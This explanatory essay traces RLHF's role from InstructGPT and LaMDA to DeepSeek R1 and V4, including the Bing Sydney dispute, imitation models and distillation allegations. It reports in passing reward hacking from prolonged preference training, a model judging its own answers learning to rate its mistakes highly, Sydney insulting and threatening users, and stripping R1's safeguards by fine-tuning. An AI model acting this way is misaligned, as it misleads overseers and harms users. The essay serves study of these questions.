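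Much of the model's improvement as an assistant came from a few thousand readable examples. After the first stage, R1 scored far above R1-Zero on following instructions and handling general requests, but much lower on mathematics. The second stage recovered most of the loss in mathematics. Scores on the two tests of general requests changed little, with one rising by about 6 points and the other falling by about 4.

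In the last stage, the two scores for general requests rose by 25.5 and 16.7 points, while mathematics and LiveCodeBench improved by less than 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning alone had done little for general requests in the second stage, so the reward models for preferences probably produced most of this gain, even though their helpfulness comparisons came from V3 rather than human annotators.

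The size of the gain is harder to trust. Language models judge both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format when it had V3 compare answers. The reward model thus learned to favour the kind of answer an Arena-Hard judge would. Users may have liked the final R1 better too, but these scores can't establish by how much.

The researchers also had to keep preference training short. They used general requests and preference rewards only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps with preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero had trained on rule-based rewards for 26 times as long as those 400 steps. Guo and colleagues concluded that training for much longer on tasks such as writing remained an unsolved problem, since nobody had a reliable enough reward. For such tasks, they used human annotation to create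 supervised examples, then ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's researchers judged R1's safety to be moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher when they added a separate risk control system. They also warned that R1's reasoning could make its answers to dangerous requests more practical if a user got around its safety training, and that anyone who downloaded the model could remove its protections by fine-tuning it.

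### V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, software tool use and general requests in one stage of reinforcement learning with GRPO. Rules determined the reward when an outcome could be checked. For general requests, a language model judged each answer against criteria written for that request, similar to Baichuan's medical checklists.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a further move away from human comparisons. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek dropped the usual reward models, which output a single number. Instead, V4 itself judges answers by reasoning about how well each one meets written criteria. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve both the model's judging and its answering. The company reported that this gave better results with only a small, varied set of human annotations.

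A model that reasons about an answer may be less likely to reward a bad one that looks good than a model that only assigns a score. But when the same model writes and judges the answers, it may miss its own mistakes or learn to rate them highly. The human annotations may guard against this, but DeepSeek's description doesn't give the number of annotations.

DeepSeek also changed how it combined different skills. It trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, following instructions and other fields, each with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. To merge more than ten of these into one model, it replaced V3.2's mixed stage of reinforcement learning with a form of distillation that minimises

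w₁ KL(π ‖ π₁) + w₂ KL(π ‖ π₂) + … + w_N KL(π ‖ π_N)

where π is the final model, π₁ to π_N are the specialists, and the weights w set the importance of each. The final model writes an answer, the specialists calculate how probable they would have made each possible next token, and training brings the final model's probabilities closer to theirs.

The final model could learn to recover from its own mistakes because the specialists assessed text it wrote, rather than giving it text to copy. The KL divergence now moved the model towards the specialists instead of holding it close to its starting point. Any human preferences in the specialists' training could reach the final model only through the probabilities the specialists assigned.

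### Does reasoning training descend from RLHF?

The first argument that training on verifiable rewards descends from RLHF is that the two methods are similar. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on verifiable rewards as using RLHF's existing objective with the reward model replaced. In the InstructGPT objective, the reward model's score r(x, y) becomes 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the KL penalty and the rest of the training loop can stay the same.

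DeepSeek's researchers placed their work in this tradition. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* credits the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to Ouyang and colleagues. It gives RLHF as a prominent example of the second step, citing the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and presents GRPO as a simpler replacement for PPO, which developers widely used for this step. DeepSeekMath was an intermediate stage because it still used a learned reward model but trained it on automatic marks. R1-Zero then used the marks directly.

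The opposing view is that R1-Zero is ordinary reinforcement learning applied to a language model. A reward for a correct answer resembles the points in an Atari game. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues hid those points from the agent and relied on people's judgements instead. DeepSeek in effect restored the score and removed the human judgements.

An outside researcher interviewed for Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* similarly considered reward-based training an imperfect fit for human reading preferences because they are subjective. Answers in mathematics and code, by contrast, can be verified. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this view. R1-Zero gained 62 percentage points on AIME from rule-based rewards, while the last stage of R1's training, which included preference rewards, added less than 2 points.

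The KL penalty is weaker evidence than it first appears that DeepSeek's method descends from RLHF. InstructGPT needed the penalty because a learned reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar answers. A program that checks an answer by comparing two numbers is equally reliable however much the language model changes. R1-Zero did not start from a supervised fine-tuned model, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift but did not keep it close to its starting point.

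DeepSeek also greatly loosened the KL penalty and PPO's limit on updates. Shao and colleagues had set the KL coefficient at 0.04, while Guo and colleagues used 0.001. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, they set ε to 10, so the algorithm could keep rewarding increases in a token's probability until it reached 11 times its value when the model wrote the answer. With OpenAI's setting, the limit was 1.2 times. Baichuan later trained its M2 medical model with GRPO and no KL penalty. If a model can learn to reason without the penalty, the penalty is in the formula more because developers inherited it than because the training needs it.

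DeepSeek's papers show that it adapted a procedure OpenAI's researchers had developed for human feedback. But human preferences can't explain R1-Zero's gains in mathematics, because they weren't part of the reward. They matter more for R1 as a chat assistant. There, DeepSeek used reward models meant to stand in for people's preferences and got large improvements on general requests, although V3 still did most of the documented judging.

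## What human feedback added beyond examples and copied answers

As R1 showed, a laboratory can gain from preference training without many human comparisons. It can also collect hundreds of thousands of comparisons and gain little over good examples. To measure what RLHF adds, a researcher needs two versions of the same model, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF as well. In late 2022, OpenAI was selling access to two models that came close to this.

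### Two OpenAI models, one with PPO

The two models were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and both descended from a base model that OpenAI had trained on text and code. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on answers written by people and on the model's own answers that graders had rated 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 using PPO with a reward model based on human comparisons, and released it on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT.

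Both models learned from human judgements. Graders rated answers, and text-davinci-002 learned to imitate the good ones but never learned from the ones they rejected. Comparing the two models shows what the reward model and reinforcement learning added to this simpler use of human feedback.

Human feedback added little on tasks with a known right answer. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested six OpenAI models on 21 datasets and found text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 about level on most tasks. One task was to decide whether the writer of a laptop review liked a particular feature. With no worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 86.4% right and text-davinci-003 got 83.8%. With three examples, they got 85.4% and 85.9%.

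Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes a model's answers more like a person's and does not directly improve its performance. Their datasets can test only the claim about performance, since a test of sentiment labels can't show which answers people would rather read. The researchers describe text-davinci-003 as worse than text-davinci-002 at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but they also list it as the best of the models at this when the prompt contains no examples. They ran text-davinci-003 on complete datasets and text-davinci-002 on at most 1,000 items from each, so small differences between the two mean little.

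Scale AI, a data-labelling company, compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on a wider range of tasks in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*. One task was to sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002 and did about as well as the older model had done with examples. PPO seems to have helped the model follow instructions that came without examples, which matters a great deal in a chatbot because few users supply them.

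Writing changed more visibly. Text-davinci-003 could write a rhyming poem on request, which text-davinci-002 mostly couldn't do. When Scale asked its own workers to judge 100 explanations of the models' classifications, they preferred the newer model's about 75% of the time, even though the older model had been given an example. The newer model also wrote more. Its summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions were about 65% longer, and when asked for a single sentence it used 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the older model. Scale thought the extra text usually helped, but it had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback for text-davinci-003 and so had a reason to favor that model.

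None of this isolates the effect of PPO. OpenAI warned in its index of models that it generally used the best data available when it trained each one, so even two models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. Text-davinci-003 came after text-davinci-002 and may have had better examples as well as a new algorithm. The InstructGPT experiment, in which people preferred the PPO model to the supervised one about 73% of the time, is better evidence because the researchers controlled both versions. Christiano, who had more reason than most to rate RLHF highly, considered the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 real but modest.

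### The dispute over Bing

If RLHF mostly prevents rare but very bad answers, average scores could miss its main benefit. This was the issue in an argument about the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, insulted some users and threatened others, sometimes with little provocation. ChatGPT very rarely did this.

In *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, contributors to the forum LessWrong collected examples of Bing Chat's misbehavior and argued about the cause. One guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and hurriedly fine-tuned an early version of GPT-4 from OpenAI on sample conversations. If so, Bing would have been an accidental experiment in training a stronger base model than ChatGPT's on supervised examples without reinforcement learning.

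The evidence for the guess was circumstantial. ChatGPT had been public for less than three months, a short time to build an RLHF system. In a fairly detailed talk about how Microsoft had prepared the model, Sarah Bird, who led its engineering team for responsible AI, described fine-tuning, simulated hostile conversations and automatic classifiers, but no reward model. Bing also tended to repeat itself, as base models do, and human graders would presumably have penalized that. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses.

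The contributor took the Journal's report as proof. But "more training" could mean more supervised examples, and Microsoft's confirmation that Bing ran on GPT-4 didn't show how anyone had fine-tuned the model. A later magazine account, drawn largely from people at Microsoft, mentioned RLHF, but how the company trained Sydney is still uncertain.

*bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* also includes different explanations from other contributors. Microsoft might have used RLHF to give the chatbot a livelier character and chosen the character badly. The hidden instructions at the start of each conversation told it to resist manipulation, which could have made it treat ordinary users with suspicion. The chatbot could also search the web, where it found articles about its own bad behaviour. Microsoft blamed conversations of 15 or more questions and the model's tendency to match users'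 tone.

A plausible reason imitation alone might fail in this way is that a supervised model learns what a good assistant writes after a good conversation. If the model writes a slightly hostile reply, that reply becomes part of the text it has to continue, and quarrels in ordinary writing usually continue. During reinforcement learning, the model trains on conversations shaped by its own replies, and low scores for hostile replies teach it to recover.

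Some people argued that Sydney was what a company got from the next best method, supervised training, and that no company could sell such a chatbot. Others replied that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Neither text-davinci-002 nor LaMDA, an earlier Google chat model, had gone through reinforcement learning, and neither repeated itself as Sydney did. The reply is strong because, even if the guess about Bing's training is correct, the episode shows only that careless fine-tuning can produce a bad chatbot, not how well careful fine-tuning would have worked.

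### How far examples went by themselves

Google had shown before InstructGPT that a model could learn to follow instructions without human comparisons. In September 2021 Jason Wei and colleagues published FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on more than 60 existing language datasets, rewritten as instructions. To test whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they held back whole categories of task. For example, they tested translation on a version trained without translation tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

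OpenAI's contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model tuned on FLAN's tasks, but Google got further with this kind of tuning by scaling it up. In 2022 it fine-tuned its PaLM model on about 1,800 tasks, and people preferred the result to plain PaLM 79% of the time on open-ended questions. Google had earlier trained LaMDA specifically for conversation. According to Zheng and colleagues, it combined several supervised techniques to make LaMDA's replies interesting, accurate and safe, but the model remained below human level in safety and in basing its statements on sources.

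The best-known case for examples alone is LIMA, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta and several universities published in May 2023. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. People then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts, and judged LIMA's as good or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4.

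LIMA explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. If so, a small number of good, varied examples should be enough. In tests on a smaller LLaMA model, doubling the number of examples did not improve the model's answers, but more varied prompts and better example answers did.

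LIMA is weaker evidence against RLHF than the 65% figure suggests. The percentages include ties, and LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models, so the comparison can't show what RLHF would have added to LIMA. The researchers also used human preferences to choose some of its training examples, much as OpenAI had done for text-davinci-002. Three-quarters of the examples came from the web, many of them from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where the researchers picked answers that readers had voted up.

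The model was also weaker where the Bing dispute suggests that RLHF may matter most. On 30 sensitive prompts, LIMA answered safely 80% of the time, and it did worse when the user's bad intention was only implied. Even a thousand excellent examples can't cover every way a user might provoke a bad answer. The researchers wrote that a product would need to be more robust.

### Copying ChatGPT

Good examples take time to write, but in early 2023 a developer could generate them with OpenAI's models for almost nothing. The method came from Self-Instruct, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues published in December 2022. They wrote 175 sample tasks and used GPT-3 to generate about 52,000 more instructions, with answers, from them. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this output brought its performance on a set of unfamiliar tasks close to that of text-davinci-001, the first model in OpenAI's text-davinci series. They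 used a base version of GPT-3, so neither the model that generated the examples nor the one trained on them had gone through RLHF.

In March 2023 a Stanford group made Alpaca by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated with text-davinci-003. The examples cost less than $500 and the fine-tuning less than $100. In an informal blind test, five of the students judged Alpaca's answer better than text-davinci-003's 90 times and worse 89 times. Within weeks, another group released Vicuna, trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. In an evaluation scored by GPT-4, Vicuna's answers reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

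Chinese developers also used OpenAI's models to generate training examples in Chinese. For BELLE, researchers at the property company Lianjia began with 175 Chinese sample tasks and used OpenAI's models to expand them into sets of up to two million examples. When they trained an openly available multilingual model on increasingly large portions of these examples, its open-ended writing kept improving, but its mathematics and programming stayed poor. MOSS, a chatbot from Fudan University, also learned from conversations that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had generated.

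Zheng and colleagues, some of whom had worked on MOSS, wrote in mid-2023 that LLaMA and a Chinese version of it had let developers quickly reach supervised fine-tuning. Most stopped there because the trial and error involved in RLHF discouraged them, and they tried to make their models safer by adding suitable examples to the fine-tuning data.

In May 2023, Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs". They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. At first the models looked excellent, and crowd workers rated about 70% of their answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

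The copies did less well on tests of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming than in the crowd workers' ratings. On tasks that the copied answers didn't cover well, the copies closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, and more copied data barely helped. A larger base model helped much more. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident and well-organised style, which impressed the crowd workers, but their answers were often full of mistakes. Copying worked better for a narrow skill. A model trained on copied answers to one type of factual question improved at that type.

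This is a serious objection to the claim that distillation could replace a strong base model, but a much weaker one to the claim that it could replace RLHF, because RLHF also adds little knowledge, as Ye and colleagues had found with text-davinci-003. Both methods mostly change how a model answers, and the Berkeley experiments show that this style is easy to copy. The Berkeley copies also wrote less toxic text than their base models, so some of ChatGPT's caution was copied along with its style.

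The mathematics explains why. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers minimises the average of −ln π(y|x), where y is an answer from the teacher π_T and π is the student. This average can be split into two parts:

−E[ln π(y|x)] = H(π_T) + KL(π_T ‖ π)

H(π_T), the teacher's entropy, measures how varied its answers are and doesn't depend on the student. Training can therefore reduce only the second part, the KL divergence between teacher and student. This moves the student towards the teacher's answer probabilities, including any changes RLHF made to them. Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain dangerous request half the time after supervised fine-tuning and 95% of the time after RLHF. A student that copies it will see refusals in about 95% of its examples of that request and will learn to refuse, even though its developer has no reward model and has never asked anyone to compare two answers.

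A Chinese developer that trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023 got some of the benefit of OpenAI's human comparisons, but not the method. With copied answers alone, it couldn't score its own model's mistakes, adapt the standard for a good answer to its own users, or improve much on ChatGPT. It would also have inherited OpenAI's preferences, including one for cautious answers, whether or not Chinese customers shared them.

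Whether preference training seems to help can also depend on the quality of the example answers used before it. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* reports that when GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the preference judgements, a model trained on both was not significantly better than one trained only on the answers. Developers had often fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations, which came from the weaker GPT-3.5, and then used GPT-4 as the judge. In that case, preference training may simply be making up for mediocre examples. These experiments used AI judgements, so they are only indirect evidence about human feedback, but they weaken any comparison of models before and after preference training in which the supervised examples were poor.

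### The distillation allegations

American companies later accused Chinese laboratories of copying on a large scale. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use its models' output to build competing models.

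OpenAI gave more detail in a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. It wrote that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had looked for ways around its access restrictions, for example by sending requests through other companies' services to hide where the requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically.

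Later that month, in a post called "Detecting and preventing distillation attacks", Anthropic accused three laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't offer in China. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, and that industry partners had in some cases seen the same behaviour.

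Anthropic also alleged that, in some requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that Claude worked as a reward model for reinforcement learning. If this is right, DeepSeek was taking Claude's judgements as well as its answers. Anthropic had trained Claude partly on human comparisons, so those judgements would have indirectly carried some human preferences into DeepSeek's training.

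The number of exchanges gives some idea of how much this could have mattered. For R1's helpfulness model, DeepSeek had V3 judge each of 66,000 pairs four times, which comes to at least 264,000 judgements. At one judgement per exchange, 150,000 exchanges would have usefully supplemented such a collection but not replaced it. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges could have supplied far more judgements, but neither MiniMax nor Moonshot is among the four developers whose papers document the early adoption of RLHF.

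Outsiders can't check these claims, because neither company released the underlying records. Both compete with the laboratories they accused, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for American controls on chip exports. In its published reply about OpenAI's models, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added their answers to V3's pretraining data. That statement covers only pretraining and doesn't address Anthropic's later charge about Claude. Critics also pointed out that the American companies had trained their own models on other people's writing without permission, which is a fair complaint about double standards but isn't evidence about what DeepSeek did.

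The allegations are limited evidence about the first Chinese chat assistants. They concern the period after R1's rivals had learned to run reinforcement learning, and Anthropic said the targets were mainly reasoning, programming and software tool use. BELLE and MOSS are better evidence for 2023 because their developers openly named the models they had copied.

### What the Chinese laboratories measured

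The Chinese papers contain a few comparisons of a model before and after preference training. The tests, judges and kinds of feedback differ, so the rows below don't form a ranking.

| Model and method | Judge | Result after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM, 32 billion parameters, PPO | People, 400 Chinese instructions | Won 30%, lost 15%, tied 55% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, PPO | People, requests for help | Won 44%, lost 30% |
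| Zheng and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, PPO | People, harmful requests | Won 62%, lost 5% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters, PPO | People, 300 Chinese instructions | Did better against GPT-3.5; no direct comparison |
| DeepSeek-R1, last stage, GRPO | A language model, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Rose from 62.1 to 87.6 |
| Baichuan 2, PPO | None | No separate test of PPO published |

With ties left out, the PPO version of ChatGLM won 67% of its human comparisons. The Fudan model won 59% on requests for help and 93% on harmful ones. OpenAI's figure for InstructGPT was about 73%, so the Chinese gains on ordinary requests were similar but somewhat smaller. This could be because Zhipu started from better supervised examples, or because its reward model was less accurate. The papers don't show which.

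The large gain on harmful requests fits the argument about Bing. A supervised model that answers most questions well may still respond badly to a hostile user, and training against its own bad answers has the most to correct in those cases. But Fudan's result comes from one small model, so it may not hold for others.

DeepSeek's 25-point gain is the hardest to attribute to human feedback, because language models supplied the helpfulness comparisons and also judged the results. None of the laboratories published a comparison between a model trained with RLHF and the same model trained on a larger or better set of answers copied from ChatGPT. That comparison would have mattered most to a company deciding how to spend its money in 2023.

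## Whether the method would have arrived without safety researchers

Two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that other people would have developed RLHF if he and his colleagues hadn't. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. They were arguing about whether safety researchers had hastened dangerous AI by making chatbots more profitable. They didn't discuss Chinese developers, but if another group would soon have published the method, Chinese laboratories could have used that group's papers instead.

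### Whether RLHF removed a commercial obstacle

Christiano thought RLHF still had little effect on what AI companies earned. Imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and developers could fix many obvious faults with cruder techniques. He expected RLHF to become more important as models improved, but by then more people would have had a reason to develop it.

Habryka found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. In his view, RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He had been telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled Christiano answering that if this were true, researchers who cared mainly about capabilities would already be working on RLHF, though he said his memory might be wrong.

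He also thought nobody else had been about to do it, because no capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF system in what he said was the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which helps his argument. But OpenAI hadn't built ChatGPT on GPT-3, and Christiano replied that the base models had improved significantly in between.

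Christiano explained ChatGPT's success differently. He said OpenAI had made it easy to try and had trained it to talk to ordinary users, whereas its earlier models were for software developers. Most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, so ChatGPT surprised them. He thought a chatbot trained only on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed the progress by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

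Habryka identified this as the likely crux. He thought good examples would have been much harder to produce. He also thought RLHF gave developers finer control, for instance in keeping a chatbot from making controversial statements, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that OpenAI had probably written examples for ChatGPT as well. He wrote that examples specify the desired behaviour more finely than comparisons do, although training on examples alone gives worse results. He blamed the failure of earlier chatbots on their much weaker base models.

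The comparisons of OpenAI's models support Christiano's view for ordinary requests, but they don't show whether a company would have risked releasing a chatbot without RLHF.

The free and convenient chat page, to which some commenters gave most of the credit, was not enough on its own. In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a free website for American users. It never became popular, and journalists soon got it to repeat conspiracy theories. But BlenderBot 3 lacked both RLHF and a base model as good as OpenAI's, so its failure fits either man's account.

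Character.AI is a better example for Christiano. Two former developers of Google's LaMDA founded the company, and in September 2022 it opened a website where people could talk to invented characters. One commenter said that people seemed impressed with it. He thought it relied mostly on prompts and on fine-tuning with role-play conversations, but that its developers might also have used RLHF. It is therefore only a possible example of a popular chatbot built without the method.

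### The argument over John Schulman

Christiano pointed mainly to John Schulman as evidence that someone else would have built RLHF. He believed Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought Schulman "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good" even without any earlier work on RLHF.

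Habryka was unconvinced, because he believed Schulman was also motivated by safety. He guessed that Schulman wouldn't have worked on RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial obstacle. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka would have been more persuaded by RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced.

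Schulman's career gives some support to both views. He was a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, along with Amodei and Christiano. When he left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, he said he wanted to focus more deeply on alignment. But he left Anthropic about six months later and joined Thinking Machines Lab, a new company that develops AI products. His best-known work before ChatGPT was on general algorithms, including TRPO, which the 2017 researchers used for their robots, and PPO.

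He would probably have applied reinforcement learning to language models sooner or later. It's less clear that he would have paid people to compare answers, since most researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 thought this impractical. Christiano wrote, based on conversations at OpenAI before he began this work, that a world in which nobody thought of using reinforcement learning on language models was "never remotely plausible". These claims are compatible, because a researcher may plan to use reinforcement learning and still expect the reward to come from a cheaper source.

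### Days, weeks or months

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of added investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano called it unreasonable to treat the release as $10 billion that would otherwise never have been invested. He thought it would be better to ask how much investment the release had brought forward, and by how long.

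In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka explained how he arrived at a number of this size. He guessed that AI investment in 2023 would total $200–500 billion, that conditions could change a year's total by about half, and that successful products accounted for about half of that change. On these guesses, successful products accounted for $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that amount.

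Another commenter thought the total was far too high. He calculated that if four technology companies each spent $50 billion in a year, they would be paying for about 55,000 people, when each had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees. He suggested a total of about $50 billion for the major companies. A smaller total would also reduce the amount Habryka could attribute to ChatGPT.

Christiano objected that if every event mattered as much as Habryka supposed, the effects would add up to far more than the real changes in investment. He later corrected part of this, noting that independent effects partly cancel. If a hundred factors each move investment up or down by $10 billion, together they typically change it by √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, not $1 trillion. Once he understood how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he was probably happy to accept an increase of $10 billion, or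 2–5%.

They then converted money into time, meaning how much sooner very powerful AI would arrive.

| Who estimated it | What the estimate covers | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | An increase of 2–5% in AI investment | 1–2 weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only one year |
| Christiano | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
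| Habryka | The effects of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he thought much of the money would go directly into building very general AI and would therefore be perhaps three to five times as harmful as other AI investment. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. When ChatGPT turned out to have the fastest-growing user base of any consumer product, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

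Habryka's "8–16 weeks" and Christiano's "few days" measure different things, so the gap between them overstates the disagreement. Habryka's figure covers ChatGPT's whole impact. He credited RLHF with at least half of that, which implies at least four to eight weeks for RLHF. Christiano's figure covers one person's share of several years' work at OpenAI. He described it as a wild guess. He thought he was probably among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top ten, and that he had added a few tenths of a percent to the rate of progress.

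None of these estimates is about when Chinese companies would have had chat assistants. A technology can reach the market a year earlier and still bring very powerful AI forward by only a few weeks, because the timing of very powerful AI depends on many other things.

Another commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF had either made no difference, because others would have developed the method anyway, or had sped up AI. Christiano answered that most work in science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner or in a different form. He had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could start on the problems it didn't solve, and he preferred it to a cruder method that would be harder to adjust. This is a good answer, but it means that companies got the method sooner too, so his defense depends on the commercial effect having been small, as he believed it was.

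### Later views

Christiano added the estimate of a few days long after he published the essay, because readers had interpreted it so differently. One of those readers, the physicist Michael Nielsen, argued in 2023 that practical alignment work makes AI systems more attractive to customers and investors and so speeds up their development. Christiano still thought RLHF was valuable, but he believed people overestimated how much it changed a model's behaviour compared with the training developers would otherwise have used.

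Lambert's 2026 textbook gives RLHF more credit, saying it made ChatGPT's enormous success possible. But *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, from the same book's website, explains why people developed RLHF without mentioning any danger from advanced AI. Many goals are hard to write as an exact reward, even when it's easy to judge whether a model has met them, and pretraining doesn't teach a model to behave like an assistant. A company with no interest in long-term safety would have faced both problems as soon as it tried to sell a chatbot.

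From early 2022, any laboratory could see a commercial reason to use RLHF. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a reaction written outside OpenAI soon after InstructGPT was published, recommended the work even to "purely capabilities focused folks", since the model had done as well as one with about a hundred times as many parameters.

Reasoning models later provided another route to reinforcement learning on language models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers could be checked, and a laboratory that can do this already has most of the software it needs to train against human preferences. But DeepSeek's algorithm was derived from PPO as OpenAI had used it for RLHF, so R1-Zero can't show when laboratories would have begun training this way without RLHF.

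Christiano also pointed out in the exchange that models might eventually predict human judgements well enough for developers to skip collecting new ones. DeepSeek did something like this when it had V3 compare answers for R1. If human comparisons had never caught on, AI judgements might have served some of the same purpose by 2025.

### What other groups had built

Researchers unconnected to safety teams were using reinforcement learning to train text models well before InstructGPT. In 2015 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook trained translation and summarisation models to score well on automatic measures of how closely a text matches one written by a person. Google added a similar step to its translation system in 2016. The automatic score went up, but human judges saw no improvement in the translations. Jiwei Li of Stanford University and his colleagues applied the idea to conversation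 that year. They had two chatbots talk to each other and rewarded replies that were coherent, added something new and were easy to answer.

Google's result was a good reason to ask people directly, and some groups did. In 2018 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues at Heidelberg University collected human ratings of 800 translations, trained a model to predict the ratings, and used its predictions as the reward for a translation system. Florian Böhm and colleagues, based mainly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, did much the same for summaries with 2,500 rated examples. They published in September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first experiments with GPT-2. Also in 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on signs of approval in users' replies. OpenAI took the KL penalty from Jaques's work.

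These papers are the best evidence for Christiano's view. By 2019 several groups had trained a text model against learned human judgements because they wanted better translations, summaries or conversations. But all the work that used real people's judgements came out after the 2017 paper, so it may not have been independent. The models were also small, and most did a single task. OpenAI later collected tens of thousands of rankings on all kinds of requests, which none of these groups had the money or customers to do.

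Google had the money to train a chat model on human ratings, and it did so with LaMDA, which it announced in May 2021 and described in full in January 2022. Raters judged whether LaMDA's replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and Google fine-tuned the model to predict those ratings as well as to write replies. To answer a user, LaMDA wrote several candidate replies, discarded any it predicted were unsafe and returned the one with the highest predicted quality.

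Suppose LaMDA writes four replies with predicted quality scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the last one fails the safety test. The user sees the reply that scored 0.7. With RLHF, the developer would also use the scores to train the model to write better replies. Google had human judgements, a model that predicted them and many experts in reinforcement learning, but it didn't combine them in this way for LaMDA.

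Google's example supports both sides. The company had come so close that it would probably have taken the last step once it had a reason to. But it went more than a year without doing so, and apart from a limited test app, it kept LaMDA from the public until it launched Bard in March 2023 under pressure from ChatGPT. LaMDA's developers worked on safety, but they focused more on harmful and biased replies than on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

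DeepMind used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a chatbot, Sparrow, before ChatGPT was released. Amelia Glaese, Nat McAleese and colleagues described it in September 2022. People chose the best of several replies, and in other conversations they tried to make Sparrow break one of 23 rules, which included bans on threats and on pretending to be human. DeepMind trained one reward model on the preferences and another on the rule violations, and used both for reinforcement learning. People who tried to make the trained model break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. Sparrow could also search the web and show the evidence for a factual answer.

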